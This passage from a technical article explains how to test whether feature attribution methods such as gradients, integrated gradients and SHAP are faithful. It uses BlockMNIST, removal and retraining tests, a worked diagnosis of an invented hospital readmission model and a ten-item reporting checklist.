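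DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew the relevant pixels. Each image has two blocks, one above the other, in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The trained networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed their predictions.

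The gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah et al. call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit in both versions of the dataset. For a simplified dataset, Shah et al. also prove that an optimal classifier exists whose gradients are equally large at every position where the signal could appear, and zero elsewhere.

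These gradients are calculated correctly, and higher precision wouldn't change them. The network has to respond to a digit in either position, so drawing part of a digit over the square pattern could change its output. The gradient measures that sensitivity, not which block the network used for this image. In the noise-free version of the simplified dataset, every position without the signal has a value of 0, so gradient × input would pick out the position with the signal. In BlockMNIST, the square pattern has bright pixels, so multiplying by the input wouldn't remove the pattern from the attribution.

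### Comparing top-ranked and random features

Removal tests need a random ranking as a baseline, because removing enough of any input changes the output. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masks the time points of a sales record in order of attribution and then in random order. It calculates the difference between the two resulting curves for each of 30 records and uses a t-test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. The attribution order changed the forecasts much faster than the random order. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, also removes features separately and correlates the effects with the attributions. This can detect errors in the middle of the ranking that comparing only the top features would miss.

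*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested size and sign separately for 116 internal features of a language model by changing each feature's strength. For one type of classifier, the size of the SHAP and IG scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects, which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation for sign was −0.05. The scores therefore weakly indicated which features mattered, but not whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

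A method that ranks components well on one task can rank them poorly on another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked attention heads and MLPs in language models and scored the resulting circuits with CPR, where higher is better. On four grammar tasks, gradient × input scored 1.10 to 1.26 and integrated gradients (IG) scored 1.10 to 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, IG scored 0.91 to 1.20, but gradient × input scored 0.14 on all four.

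### Objections to removal and retraining tests

One objection to removal tests is that a network may react to the unnatural look of an input with missing features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this problem on a network with hand-set weights. The network counts the pixels of certain preset colours and picks the most common colour, so the relevant pixels are known exactly. To imitate how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar images, the researchers added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count. With these channels, removal tests became unreliable measures of whether an attribution was correct.

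One answer is to train the network on inputs with missing features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, in its definition of faithfulness, that attributions predict the effects of changes to the input and that the model's training covered those changes. Few existing networks have had such training.

Removal can also miss redundant features, as in the earlier ReLU example. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that retraining has a similar weakness. If a network relies on x₁, a new network trained without x₁ may be just as accurate using x₂, so x₁ would wrongly appear unimportant. With images, the new network can also infer the class from the pattern of blank pixels.

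Two reasonable tests can give opposite verdicts on which of two explanations is better, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines. For example, f = max(a, b) + 0.1c equals 1.1 when all three features equal 1. The table compares an explanation that ranks a first with one that ranks c first.

| | a | c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
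| Fall in output if the feature is removed | 0 | 0.1 | c |
| Fall in output if only the feature is kept | 0.1 | 1.0 | a |

The first row measures comprehensiveness, where a larger fall is better, and the second measures sufficiency, where a smaller fall is better. Removing a and b together would lower the output by 1, which shows why a test should also remove features in groups.

Planting a known feature in the data avoids some of these problems. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs of two bird species, then altered the images of one class, for example by adding a watermark. Only the alteration could predict the label, so any accurate network had to use it. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these networks, attribution methods should have placed nearly all of the attribution on the altered region. None did so consistently. SHAP,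 the best of the five methods, placed an average of only 69 per cent there when the region covered 40 per cent of the image.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a network may not use all the planted features. One of their networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy while ignoring the relevant objects in the centre of the image and using only those at the edge. Setting the weights by hand, as Hao did with LSTMs, removes this uncertainty.

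### A diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose a hospital's network predicts whether a patient will be readmitted. For one patient, the software reports a probability of 1 and gradients between 1.5e-10 and 9.2e-9. Body weight ranks first, which surprises the doctors. All these numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Earlier admissions | Creatinine | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability, float32 | 9.2e-9 | 4.6e-9 | 1.1e-9 | 2.3e-10 | 1.5e-10 |
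| Gradient of the probability, float64 | 1.5e-11 | 7.6e-9 | 1.5e-9 | 3.0e-10 | 6.1e-10 |
| Gradient of the log-odds | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Standardised gradient of the log-odds | 0.015 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| IG for the log-odds | 0.02 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Fall in log-odds when replaced | 0.0 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

1. **Record the output and the number format.** The analyst finds that the software differentiated the probability in float32. A reported probability of exactly 1 means that softmax may have lost part of the gradient.

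2. **Switch to log-odds.** Calculated from the logits, the log-odds are 18. Weight drops from first place to last, because a kilogram lowers the logits for readmission and no readmission almost equally. The float32 calculation had lost the first of these effects and kept the second.

3. **Recompute in float64.** The log-odds gradients agree with the float32 values to four significant digits, so rounding no longer affects the order. The float64 gradients of the probability are the log-odds gradients multiplied by 1.5e-8. That common factor made the correct scores tiny, and rounding then changed their order.

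4. **Standardise the units.** The standard deviations among patients are 15 kg for weight, 2 admissions, 0.5 mg/dL for creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), 20 mmHg for blood pressure and 15 years for age. Multiplying the gradients by these moves creatinine from second place to fourth.

5. **Compare with IG.** The analyst averages IG over 100 baseline patients, drawn at random from the training data, and repeats this 20 times with new draws. Creatinine now ranks first, with 12.6 of the total difference of 20 in log-odds. This patient's level is far above average, where the network's response has flattened, so the gradient at that point is small. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 500 changes the creatinine score by 0.2 and the others by less than 0.001.

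6. **Remove features.** Replacing the patient's creatinine with the baseline patients' values lowers the log-odds by an average of 12.3, which supports IG's ranking. Replacing creatinine and earlier admissions together lowers them by 17.4, compared with an average of 7.9 over all ten pairs of features.

7. **Apply the noise threshold.** Blood pressure leads age by an average of 0.02, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs. The average over 20 runs would need to exceed 1.96 × 0.07/√20, or about 0.03. All the other gaps are well above their thresholds.

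The result is a partial ranking: creatinine, then earlier admissions, then blood pressure and age together, then weight. More runs might separate blood pressure from age, but a difference of 0.02 in log-odds has no practical importance.

The standardised gradients describe small changes, not removals, so they aren't wrong. When methods disagree like this, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that the methods explain the same output and features, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors. Here, the only difference left after those checks is that one method uses the slope at a single point and the other uses an average slope, which explains creatinine's low rank.

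The full ranking could have been readable if blood pressure had led age by 0.1. None of it would have been readable if the order had changed from run to run, or if removing the top-ranked features had affected the output no more than removing randomly chosen ones.

### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The last column fills it in for the hospital's patient.

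| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | Readmission network; log-odds of 18 |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Five measurements; signed scores without rescaling |
| R3 | Baseline | 20 draws of 100 training patients; average log-odds of −2 |
| R4 | Meaning of a missing feature | Value taken from a baseline patient |
| R5 | Path or sampling method | Straight line, 500 steps |
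| R6 | Mathematical guarantees | Completeness holds; scores need not equal removal effects |
| R7 | Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Seeds listed; creatinine changed by 0.2 between 50 and 500 steps |
| R8 | Randomisation checks | Signed rank correlation of 0.05 with a random-weight network, over 500 patients |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Top two features: 17.4, average pair: 7.9; only blood pressure and age changed places between runs |
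| R10 | Known weaknesses | Age and blood pressure are correlated, so replacing one can create an unlikely patient |

The ten items don't include the number format, even though using float32 made weight rank first in this example. The format fits best under R7, along with the difference between the float32 and float64 scores. For a ranking of tiny scores, R7 should also include the spread of each gap, so that readers can apply the 2.8s rule.
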